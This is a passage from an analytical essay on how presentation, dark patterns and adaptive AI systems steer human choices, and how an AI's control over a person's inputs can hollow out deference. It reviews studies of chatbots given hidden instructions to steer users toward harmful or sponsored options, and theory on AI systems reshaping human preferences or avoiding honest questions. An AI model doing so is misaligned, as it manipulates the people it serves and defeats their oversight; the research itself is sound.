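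The digits carried no information about the goods, but higher digits led students to bid more. Students in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet whatever their digits, nearly all the students bid more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. A shop could have reliably learned from these bids which wine its customers preferred, but not how much the wine was worth to them.

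Later studies found smaller effects. Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues found anchoring again in *Anchoring and cognitive ability* (2010), but it was weaker among people who scored higher on a cognitive test. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects on bids for common goods and none on bids for lotteries. Arbitrary numbers can probably change some bids, but the gap between $16 and $56 is not a reliable measure of how much.

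### Defaults and other nudges

Defaults have produced some of the largest differences in this literature. Deceptive Design reproduces data on organ donation in Europe that Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein published in 2003. In countries where people had to opt in, between 4.25% and 27.5% had consented to donate. Where the law presumed consent unless people opted out, the figures ran from 85.9% to 99.98%. The countries differ in other ways too, but Chile's consumer agency found a similarly large effect in a test with over 70,000 people. The share of people rejecting tracking cookies was 86 percentage points higher when a website rejected them by default than when it accepted them by default.

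A default can work because people don't notice they can change it, because changing it takes effort, or because they read it as advice. Someone registered as an organ donor by default may never have thought about donation. According to Deceptive Design, the economist Richard Thaler found that hospital staff usually ask the family before taking organs, and often disregard presumed consent because it doesn't record an actual choice. He preferred to make people state their choice when they renew their driving licence.

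Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and their prices essentially unchanged. Most nudges are milder than defaults. In 2013 the British government tested eight versions of a web page inviting people to become organ donors on over a million visitors. The most successful version included a question about whether the visitor would accept a transplant if they needed one, and it raised the share who registered from 2.3% to 3.2%.

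In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined over 440 estimates of the effect of nudges from more than 200 studies and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, so an average of published results tends to be too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data and estimated an average of 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. They added that the results varied enough for some nudges to work even if the average one does not.

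*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids much of this problem by using the complete records of two American organisations that run nudge trials for government. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge changed the outcome by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. Very few of the government trials changed a default, so the lower figure is weak evidence about defaults. The effects of letters, labels and defaults differ widely, which an average obscures, and a seller can use whichever one works.

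### Screens that make refusal difficult

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested web pages designed to get people to agree to something they might not want. Nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy and then received what looked like a real offer of a data-protection plan, free at first and then billed monthly.

The control group could simply accept or decline. People who saw the mild version chose between accepting, which the page recommended, and "other options". To decline, they then had to say that they didn't want to protect their data and give a reason. In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline had to view screens about identity theft, with a countdown before they could move on, and then answer a confusingly worded question.

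| Version | Accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Accept or decline | 11.3% |
| Mild | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% |

Raising the monthly price made no clear difference to how many people accepted. Many of them may have misread the question or just wanted to get past the screen, since people weighing the plan against its cost would probably have accepted less often at the higher price. In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse all worked well, while warnings that the offer would soon end did not.

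The aggressive version also made people angry, which would matter to a company that wanted to keep its customers. The mild version more than doubled sign-ups without a similar backlash. Less educated people were more susceptible to it, even though everyone in the group saw the same screens.

### Television advertising

If presentation could easily change what people want, mass advertising should be one of the best ways to do it. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, measured how television advertising affected sales of 288 consumer brands in the United States. Firms advertise more where and when they expect to sell more, so simply comparing sales at high and low levels of advertising would exaggerate its effect. The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between television markets, where people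 shop in similar conditions but see different amounts of advertising.

For the median brand, a 1% increase in advertising raised sales by about 0.014%, after allowing for effects that build up over time. If that held for larger changes, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. About two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of brands, the last dollar spent on advertising brought in less than a dollar of profit.

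Most viewers already knew these established brands, whereas an advertisement for a new product can tell people that it exists. The study doesn't measure what would happen if a famous brand stopped advertising for decades, but it does show that a firm with a large budget and professional help usually can't get many people to switch brands by showing everyone the same message more often.

### Near-equals and strong preferences

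Like the animal experiments, decoy experiments on people usually begin with near-equal options, which Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) identify as a clear limitation of the research. The same influence has very different effects depending on the buyer's initial preference. Suppose a change in presentation multiplies everyone's odds of choosing product B over product A by the same factor. A factor of 1.08 matches the larger effect in the wine study, and a factor of 5.7 matches the effect of the aggressive sign-up screens.

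| Chance of choosing B beforehand | Odds multiplied by 1.08 | Odds multiplied by 5.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.9% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 38.8% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The weaker influence has little effect on anyone who isn't undecided. Even under the stronger one, someone with a firm preference for A still chooses it about 95% of the time. Real influences may not multiply everyone's odds equally, and a default that people don't notice can completely override a strong preference. But this simple model shows why a large effect in an experiment with near-equal options doesn't imply that the same input could make people buy something they dislike.

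A shop can't tell from equal total sales whether individual customers are undecided. Two wines may sell equally well because every customer is indifferent, or because half love one and half love the other. If every customer is indifferent, a change in presentation that multiplies each customer's odds of choosing wine B by 1.08 raises B's share from 50% to 51.9%. The same change raises it only to 50.08% if half the customers initially choose B 99% of the time and the other half choose it 1% of the time.

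A buyer who knows two options well and finds them about equally good loses little by being steered toward one. But preferences can also be weak because a product is unfamiliar, as Huber, Payne and Puto pointed out in their reply. Someone who has never compared pension funds may be indifferent between two that will leave them with very different incomes.

### Unstable preferences or unwanted purchases?

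Anchoring is the best evidence here that people lack a settled preference. The students had no wrong form to fill in and nothing to gain by bidding near their own digits, yet the amount they would pay for the same keyboard varied with those arbitrary digits. Later effects were smaller, so this instability may be mostly limited to goods whose price people don't know. Decoy effects among numerical options also suggest unstable preferences, because people see all the options and can choose any of them equally easily. The instability seems to affect mainly choices that were already close.

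The donor figures are different because someone who never fills in the form may have a stable preference that the register doesn't record, and would refuse if asked, or may have no preference because they have never thought about donation. Making people answer, as Thaler suggested, would help distinguish these cases, although the wording of the question could still influence them. Cookie settings raise the same difficulty, since people may leave a box alone because they agree, don't care or want to read the page.

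The control group for the sign-up screens provides a more direct check. About 11% of people accepted when refusing was easy, so most of the extra acceptances in the other groups probably came from people who would have declined if one click had been enough. Some misunderstood the question and others gave up. The countdown and the trick question could get them to accept without making the plan any more attractive to them.

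## Does a system that adapts to the chooser have more influence?

A computer program can track what each person does and choose the next input accordingly, unlike a shop's shelves, which look the same to every customer. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people in three simple tasks and then tested the programs on several hundred volunteers. More recent experiments use chatbots, which can also present arguments.

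### Training a program to steer people

The researchers first collect data from people doing a task without steering, and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what has happened so far. They then train a second program, the adversary, to select inputs that lead the network to make a particular choice. The adversary trains on the network because it needs far more trials than people could provide.

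When a real person does the task, the network tracks the person's choices instead of making its own. It updates its predictions after each choice, and the adversary uses those predictions to select the next input. In a simpler version, the adversary gets no information about the person's choices and relies only on its training.

The adversary fits the earlier definition of a more capable agent, even though the networks that predicted people's choices had no more than ten cells each.

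### Choices, mistakes and trust

In the choice task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times. Each choice produced either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It aimed to get the person to choose one square, say the left one, as often as possible. But it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't reward only the left one.

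People see only the result of the square they choose, which gives the adversary a way round this rule. Suppose someone chooses left 70 times and right 30 times, and the adversary predicts every choice correctly. It can place all 50 rewards on trials when the person chooses left. The person then experiences:

- left: 25 rewards in 70 choices, or 36%
- right: 0 rewards in 30 choices, or 0%

The real adversary could not predict this well, but it used the same approach in simulations. In one, it rewarded the left square repeatedly at the start, then used up the right square's rewards once the simulated person settled on the left. Another simulated person tended to go back to the left after trying the right without success, so the adversary put a reward on the right square just after they switched back.

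The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% one might expect if equal numbers of rewards made the squares equally attractive, rather than with a control group. An observer who checked only the totals would see 25 rewards for each square and might conclude that people simply preferred the target.

The second task required people to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only where the rare shapes appeared in the sequence of 350 trials, and it received no information about the person's responses. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors. The 139 volunteers who faced the adversary averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001).

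The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a volunteer received 20 units and chose how many to send to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments.

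Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible, and it left a smaller gap than the selfish adversary or random repayments. For example, if the investor kept 10 units and sent 10, the partner received 30 and returned about a third, so each ended up with about 20. The same method can steer people towards a fair result.

### The value of knowing the chooser

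Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the choice task on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps an estimate of each option's value and revises it after each reward. They tested each adversary on both kinds of simulated chooser. The figures show how often the chooser picked the target square.

| Adversary trained on | Tested on simulated Q-learning | Tested on simulated people |
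|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its influence when it faced a different kind of chooser from the one it modeled. Its success therefore depended on an accurate model of how its target learns, not just on tactics that work on any chooser.

But the table compares kinds of chooser, not individuals. To find out how much an adversary gains by following each person's choices, researchers would have to run the same task with and without that information. Dezfouli and colleagues did not do this for any of the three tasks. The volunteers in the space-bar task made extra errors even though the adversary had no information about them individually, so some of the influence must come from information about people in general.

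Other researchers have continued work on the prediction step. *Using deep learning to predict human decisions* used data from 965 people who each chose among four doors 150 times while the rewards behind the doors slowly changed. A network learned to predict a person's next choice from their previous four choices and rewards.

Designers can also change people to fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers worked with a method that trains AI systems on people's stated preferences. They taught some people to state preferences the way a particular mathematical model assumes. With one model, this helped a system infer goals that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than it did with untrained people, but the results with another model were comparatively poor. In either case, whoever trains the people has some control over the preferences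 the system infers.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

Chatbots can steer people by talking to them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that doesn't exist or blaming oneself for a conflict. People rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI assistants. The first was neutral and tried to help them. The second had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same instruction plus a set of established psychological tactics.

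| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | Switched to a harmful option (personal problems) | Switched to the best option (purchases) | Switched to the best option (personal problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

For switches to a harmful option, the effect sizes were between 0.64 and 0.68. The measure is Cohen's h, which expresses the difference between two percentages, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the first two purchase figures, but those don't match the stated effect size.)

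The neutral assistant actively helped people, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by one assistant with the good done by the other. The study had no group that decided alone, so we can't separate the two. People also had nothing to lose by following bad advice about an imaginary purchase, and may have given it less thought than they would if their own money were at stake.

The list of tactics made no clear difference to how many people switched, but it may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase decisions, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim. Most people in both groups still described the assistant as helpful.

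### Selling books in conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested persuasion with real products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The readers expected to receive the book afterwards. (The researchers discovered after collecting the data that they couldn't supply the books, and paid people the price of the book instead.)

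A fifth of the books each person saw, selected at random, counted as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers assigned people to five groups:

- **Search placement:** a search engine put sponsored books at the top of each page without saying so.
- **Chat placement:** a chatbot showed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
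- **Active persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labels and a warning:** the chatbot had the same instructions, but people knew in advance that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed intent:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each person's detection score is the percentage of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The scores below are group averages.

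| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues found that replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade people raised that share by 34 percentage points. They tested five leading models from different companies and found no significant differences between them.

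Detection scores were low mostly because many people noticed no bias. In the active persuasion group, people who did report bias named books they thought the chatbot had promoted, and about 80% of those books were sponsored. When the chatbot concealed its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but the share reporting bias was not significantly higher than with the search engine.

The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The plausible effect ranges from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so a useful benefit is still possible. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled group, in a second study. Most people in the labelled group reported no bias despite the labels. Some may not have counted openly labelled promotion as bias, but the labels clearly didn't stop the chatbot's arguments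 from working.

### What buyers did after disclosure

After choosing a book, each person could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then explained the experiment, said which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

| Group | Kept the book before disclosure | Kept the book after disclosure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
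| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Labels and a warning | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Concealed intent | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The fall in the search group could easily be due to chance, but the falls in the other groups could not (p < 0.001). Before disclosure, the share of people who kept the book did not differ significantly between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had only gone along with the chatbot should have been quicker to take the cash. They add that most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the persuasion.

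This is some evidence that buyers didn't feel cheated, but the size of the fall is easy to misread. In the active persuasion group, about 152 of the 404 people kept their book at first. After disclosure, 26 of them (about 17%) switched to cash, and five people switched from cash to the book. The other 252 had taken the dollar at first, so their choice could change only if they came to want the book more. The group also includes the 39% who had chosen a book the chatbot wasn't promoting. If all the switching came from the 247 people with sponsored books, the net fall among them was 8.5 points.

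The offer also compared the book with a dollar, not with the other books. A buyer might think a sponsored novel was worth more than $1 and still wish they had picked another novel that the chatbot had described unfavorably. The gap between 26.8% and 61.2% shows that many buyers would not have chosen a sponsored book without the persuasion, whatever they thought of it afterwards.

The chatbot may also still have been influencing people who kept the book. Buyers who learn that a book is sponsored still don't know which of the chatbot's claims about it were exaggerated. The chatbots often made claims about a book's reception that had no support in the catalogue, and occasionally made claims that contradicted it.

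Switching to cash doesn't prove that someone regretted the choice either, because they may have liked the book but been annoyed at being manipulated. The labelled group supports this reading, since about as many of them switched even though they already knew which books were sponsored. The explanation after the experiment, which presented the chatbot's behaviour as manipulation, seems to have affected them in a way that the labels had not. Whether endorsement after disclosure could serve as a test of a legitimate choice is a separate question, which these buyers' single choice between a book and $1 can't settle.

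### Adaptation or more argument?

The book experiment doesn't show how much of the chatbot's influence came from adapting to each reader. To measure that, Salvi and colleagues would have needed a group that received sales talk that was equally fluent but not adapted to each reader. For example, they could have shown some readers the messages that the chatbot had written for other people who wanted similar books.

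They did analyse which tactics went with successful persuasion. The chatbot in the active persuasion group connected sponsored books to a reader's stated tastes much more often than it did other books. Across the three persuasion groups, conversations that used this tactic only for sponsored books were 11.8 points more likely to end with the reader choosing one. But two other tactics had stronger associations:

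- adding caveats and warnings to the other books: 20.9 points
- describing the other books in a flat, minimal way: 18.9 points

These are correlations. The chatbot chose its tactics during the conversation, so a reader who was already interested in a sponsored book may have said more that the chatbot could use to persuade them. Still, a salesperson could disparage rival products without knowing anything about the customer.

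In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points on average. Elite competitive debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and 9.7 after they had studied and practised against the AI that had beaten them.

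The researchers then made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. It now did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 |
| Delay before each message | under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Factual claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |

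The restricted AI could still read and respond to each reply, and its conversations had about as many turns. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at spotting false claims. So the AI's advantage over people seems to come mainly from saying more, although shorter messages may also have left it less room to tailor an argument. The comparison doesn't measure what adaptation adds, because human persuaders adapt to the other person too.

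### Low stakes and similar books

The book experiment also made persuasion easier in some ways than a real purchase would. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books that best matched a request, and one of the five was randomly selected as the sponsored book, so all five were reasonable answers and a reader lost little by taking the sponsored one. The readers weren't spending their own money, and more than 60% preferred $1 to a book, though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40.

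Active persuasion by the chatbot multiplied the odds of choosing a sponsored book by about 4.3 compared with chat placement. The aggressive sign-up screens described earlier multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 5.7 without adapting to anyone. The two experiments involved very different decisions, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that a system must adapt to have a large effect. If the chatbot multiplied every reader's odds equally, it would raise a 1% chance of choosing a particular book to only about 4%.

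A real advertiser might do better than this chatbot, because it could promote the products each customer was most likely to accept instead of picking them at random. The experiment also lasted only one session, and repeated conversations could build trust or make people more suspicious. Salvi and colleagues explicitly instructed the chatbots to persuade. In the chat placement group, where the chatbots had no such instructions, they used almost identical language for sponsored and other books, so the results don't suggest that these models promote products without being told to.

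### Giving away real money

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some or all of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people chatted with an AI system, 1,019 with one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the same charity, and 341 with a chatbot about an unrelated topic. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

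The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average compared with the unrelated chat, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Donors gave up money they could have kept, so this is a stronger test than an opinion rating or a hypothetical purchase, though a pound is a small amount. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

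The effects on opinions also faded. The researchers contacted people from the policy discussions again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Someone who can arrange one conversation can affect a decision made right afterwards, but may need many more conversations to sustain the effect.

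### Evidence from real conversations

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether a chatbot changed what someone bought. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 real conversations in which people sought help with a purchase, most of them about places to stay. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them, but only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase. None recorded whether the user bought anything. Tannenbaum works for a company that helps brands measure how they appear in AI answers, and a single AI assistant classified the conversations without an independent check.

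Tannenbaum also cites a survey of 2,338 American adults in which 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. Almost the same share said a chatbot had led them to decide against a purchase. These figures cover all of a person's past conversations, so they can be high even if a single conversation rarely has an effect. If each conversation about shopping had a 5% chance of leading to a purchase, someone who had 17 of them would have a 58% chance of buying at least once.

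### Does influence grow with capability?

The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* predicts that the power to manipulate people will grow as AI becomes more capable. The evidence so far is broadly consistent with this. Hackenburg and colleagues report that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people and couldn't match professional debaters, but the newer systems they tested were more persuasive than both debaters and canvassers. However, the earlier and later studies used different topics, instructions and opponents, so general capability may not explain the whole change.

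Comparisons between models give less support. The five models in the book experiment were about equally persuasive, but each spoke to only about 80 people in each group, too few to detect a modest difference. All five were also among the strongest models available, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of large differences in capability. Salvi and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Hackenburg and others (2025), *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, whose title suggests that gains in persuasion shrink as models get larger, at least when the model sends only one message.

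Two narrower abilities have clearer effects, and a system could have either without being more intelligent in general. In the choice task, a more accurate model of the chooser gave the adversary much more influence, at least in simulation. In the policy discussions, the AI had an advantage over experts because it could write more and faster. An AI that already writes almost instantly has little to gain from more speed, and people can read only so much, so future gains in persuasion may depend more on how well systems predict the person they are talking to. None of these experiments measured how much more persuasive better predictions would make an AI in conversation.

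## Why does control over the inputs undermine deference?

An agent that defers to another's choices gives up the power to overrule them, but it may still decide what options the other agent has, what that agent knows and how it lives before choosing. If these things affect the choice enough, the deferring agent loses little by giving up that power.

### The argument in steps

1. Deferring to an agent means acting on what it chooses.
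2. What it chooses depends on its inputs.
3. The deferring agent sets some of those inputs and can predict their effects.
4. It can therefore obtain any choice that one of those inputs produces, and then act on it.
5. So deference rules out only the outcomes that it cannot make the other agent choose.

The choices in step 4 are the reachable choices. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the more capable agent gains 10 from A, 4 from B and 20 from C. It can use any of three inputs.

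| Input | The other agent chooses | Gain to the more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 |
| Second | B | 4 |
| Third | B | 4 |

The more capable agent prefers C, but no input leads the other agent to choose C, so deference rules it out. It uses the first input, and the other agent chooses A. The more capable agent would have acted just as readily on a choice of B, so anyone who checks its record will find that it has honoured every choice.

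If the more capable agent were free to overrule the weaker one, it would take C and gain 20. If it deferred and picked an input at random, it would gain 6 on average. By deferring but choosing the input deliberately, it gains 10, which recovers 4 of the 14 points it would lose by deferring with a random input.

How well deference protects the weaker agent depends on which choices the more capable agent can bring about by changing the inputs. If all three inputs led the weaker agent to choose B, the more capable agent would have to accept B. If there were instead a fourth input that led to C, deference would not rule out any choice.

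The example leaves out what is good for the other agent, which might be better off with A than with B. If it is, that is because the two agents' interests happen to coincide, not because of deference.

Step 3 assumes that the more capable agent can predict the person's choice. The argument holds even though someone who hears a prediction about their own choice can do the opposite, because the agent can keep its prediction to itself. If the agent knows how the person will react to hearing a prediction, announcing one is another input.

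An agent that doesn't want to steer a weaker agent's preferences still has to give it some input. The parrot's keeper must put the bowls somewhere, and if the keeper knows what each arrangement leads to, the keeper chooses the result by choosing where to put them.

### When inputs only shift the odds

Real inputs rarely settle a choice completely. In a more realistic version of the example, each input gives each choice some probability.

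| Input | A | B | C | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 25% | 5% | 9.0 |
| Second | 20% | 75% | 5% | 6.0 |
| Third | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7.4 |

The more capable agent uses the first input and gains 9 on average. Deference no longer rules out any outcome, but it limits how likely the agent can make each one. No input makes C more than 10% likely.

That limit applies to a single choice, and the more capable agent may be able to ask again. Suppose A and B last for a day, while C is permanent, like selling a house. If the agent offers the same choice every day with the third input, and each day's answer is independent, the chance of getting C within 20 days is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real answers aren't independent, since someone who has turned down C nineteen times probably dislikes it. But anyone who can repeat the offer until they get C has more power than someone who can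 make it only once.

### Making preferences cheap to satisfy

Control over the inputs can undermine deference even when the more capable agent's only aim is to satisfy the weaker agent's preferences. It can do so either by giving the weaker agent what it wants or by changing the inputs so that the weaker agent wants something easier to provide.

Suppose the manager of a care home earns a bonus that depends on how often the residents get what they want. The residents want to go out every day, but the staff can manage this on only 60% of days, so the manager scores 60. If the residents wanted to watch television instead, the staff could provide it every day. The residents could then truthfully say that they always get what they want, and the manager would score 100. If the effort of changing their tastes is equivalent to losing 10 points, the manager still ends up with 90 instead of 60.

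Stuart Armstrong has described the same incentive in an AI system whose task is to satisfy human preferences and which can also change them. Such a system would do best if people held whichever preferences are easiest for it to satisfy to a high degree. The result might be an "engineered fanatic", whom the system has given one particular set of values, or a "yes-man", who agrees to anything the system suggests.

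Armstrong considered detecting fanatics by making an arbitrary change to the scoring and checking whether people's final preferences change with it. If they do, the system that serves them has probably been shaping those preferences. Suppose the care home's bonus scheme starts to count outings double, so that going out on 60% of days scores 120. A manager who couldn't affect what the residents want would arrange as many outings as possible under either scheme, so the change would make no difference. But a manager who can change their tastes now has a reason to make them love outings. Armstrong recognised that the test doesn't detect yes-men, because a resident who agrees to everything is easy to satisfy under any scheme.

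According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), researchers formalised this incentive for recommender systems in 2022, and later work extended the analysis to AI systems that learn from rewards more generally. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, notes that the problem would remain even if people could always switch such a system off. People who have come to want what the system provides have little reason to switch it off.

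Changing someone's tastes may take more than the 10 points in the example, though, and the persuasion effects described earlier mostly faded within months.

### Choices as evidence

Another argument is that a capable agent should defer for its own reasons. If it wants to give people what they want but isn't sure what that is, their choices are evidence of it. Neth examines a model of this argument, the Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017.

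In an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. It has three options:

- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Booking without asking is worth 10 on average.
- Proposing the hotel and letting Alice decide is worth 18. There is a 60% chance that she wants it, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and otherwise she refuses and gets 0.

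Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if Alice accepts exactly the proposals that are good for her, Rob never does worse by deferring. Rob does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the hotel would be good or bad for her.

The proof assumes that Alice's answer reliably reflects what she wants. Suppose Rob can word the proposal so that Alice accepts an unwanted hotel with probability s, however much she would dislike it. An unwanted booking is worth −20 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × s × 20 = 18 − 8s.

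| Chance that Alice accepts an unwanted hotel | Chance that she wants it, if she accepts | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 18 |
| 25% | 86% | 16 |
| 50% | 75% | 14 |
| 100% | 60% | 10 |

In the last row, Alice accepts the hotel whether or not she wants it. Rob learns nothing from her answer, and the result is the same as if it had booked without asking, except that it can now point to her approval. If Rob allows for its own influence, it still thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel. If it ignores that influence, it becomes certain that she wants it and may book similar hotels. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the general difficulty that an AI system estimates a person's well-being from their behaviour, feedback and language, while its own actions can shape what the person wants and believes.

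The table also gives Rob a good reason to ask fairly, since 18 is more than 10. But this assumes that Rob is trying to satisfy the preferences Alice had before it asked. Suppose instead that it counts the preferences she has afterwards, and that it can make her value the hotel by 40 more. The booking is then worth between 0 and 100 to her, or 50 on average, so Rob does much better by changing her preferences than by learning them. The theorem behind the argument for deference implies that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse, but it assumes that learning leaves the agent's utility function unchanged. Neth points out that Rob's proposal might break this assumption by changing Alice's preferences, but sets the complication aside.

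Unreliable answers can also give Rob a reason not to ask. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40 and asking first has an expected value of 40.5, so her answer adds only 0.5. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Neth has in mind errors such as mishearing, lying and self-deception, but an agent could also make someone's answers less reliable, for example by asking confusing questions, which would weaken its own reason to listen to them.

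### When an agent can predict the answer

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. In a deliberately absurd example, the agent thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and can ask which is right before it acts.

If the agent thinks both answers are equally likely, it should ask. Half the time it learns that cake is right and scores 1, and half the time it learns that death is right and scores 3, for an average of 2. If it didn't ask, it would cause three deaths, which has a 50% chance of being right and so is worth 1.5 on average.

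Now suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking is worth only 1, because the agent will then value only cakes and can make just one. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because in this design the agent's values stay evenly split until someone tells it the answer. So it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would want to ask, and would even give something up to hear the answer.

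Armstrong lists ways such an agent could influence the answers it gets. It could choose whom to ask, question people when they are tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. It could also present whichever of two similar versions of a moral problem produces the reaction it wants.

His paper suggests a condition that separates learning from steering. An agent that is 50% sure of something may become certain either way after asking, but its possible later beliefs should still average 50%, just as the beliefs of the buyer who saw the seller's test had to average to the prior. If the agent expects a question to move it towards "cake" on average, it is either ignoring something it already knows or choosing the answer. The condition rules out this simple case but not others. For example, the agent might expect to hear that the right option is whichever one is harder to produce. This favours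 neither cake nor death, so the average stays at 50%, but the agent still has a reason not to ask.

### Soares and Christiano on weak agents

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano debated whether a powerful AI system would care, even slightly, about what weaker agents want. Christiano thought it plausible, pointing out that humans care a little about the preferences of agents too weak to threaten them, and would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources protecting those preferences. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

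Soares doubted that a small amount of care would do much good, because an agent can satisfy preferences in so many ways. If it granted people's wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves. He also asked whether satisfying a baby's preferences would include letting it grow up. An agent could act on revealed, stated or idealised preferences (what someone would want if they were better informed and had reflected), and each could lead to a different future.

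He worried mainly that creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent might endorse each step in a series and still reach an outcome they would have rejected if anyone had first worked out what they would want on reflection.

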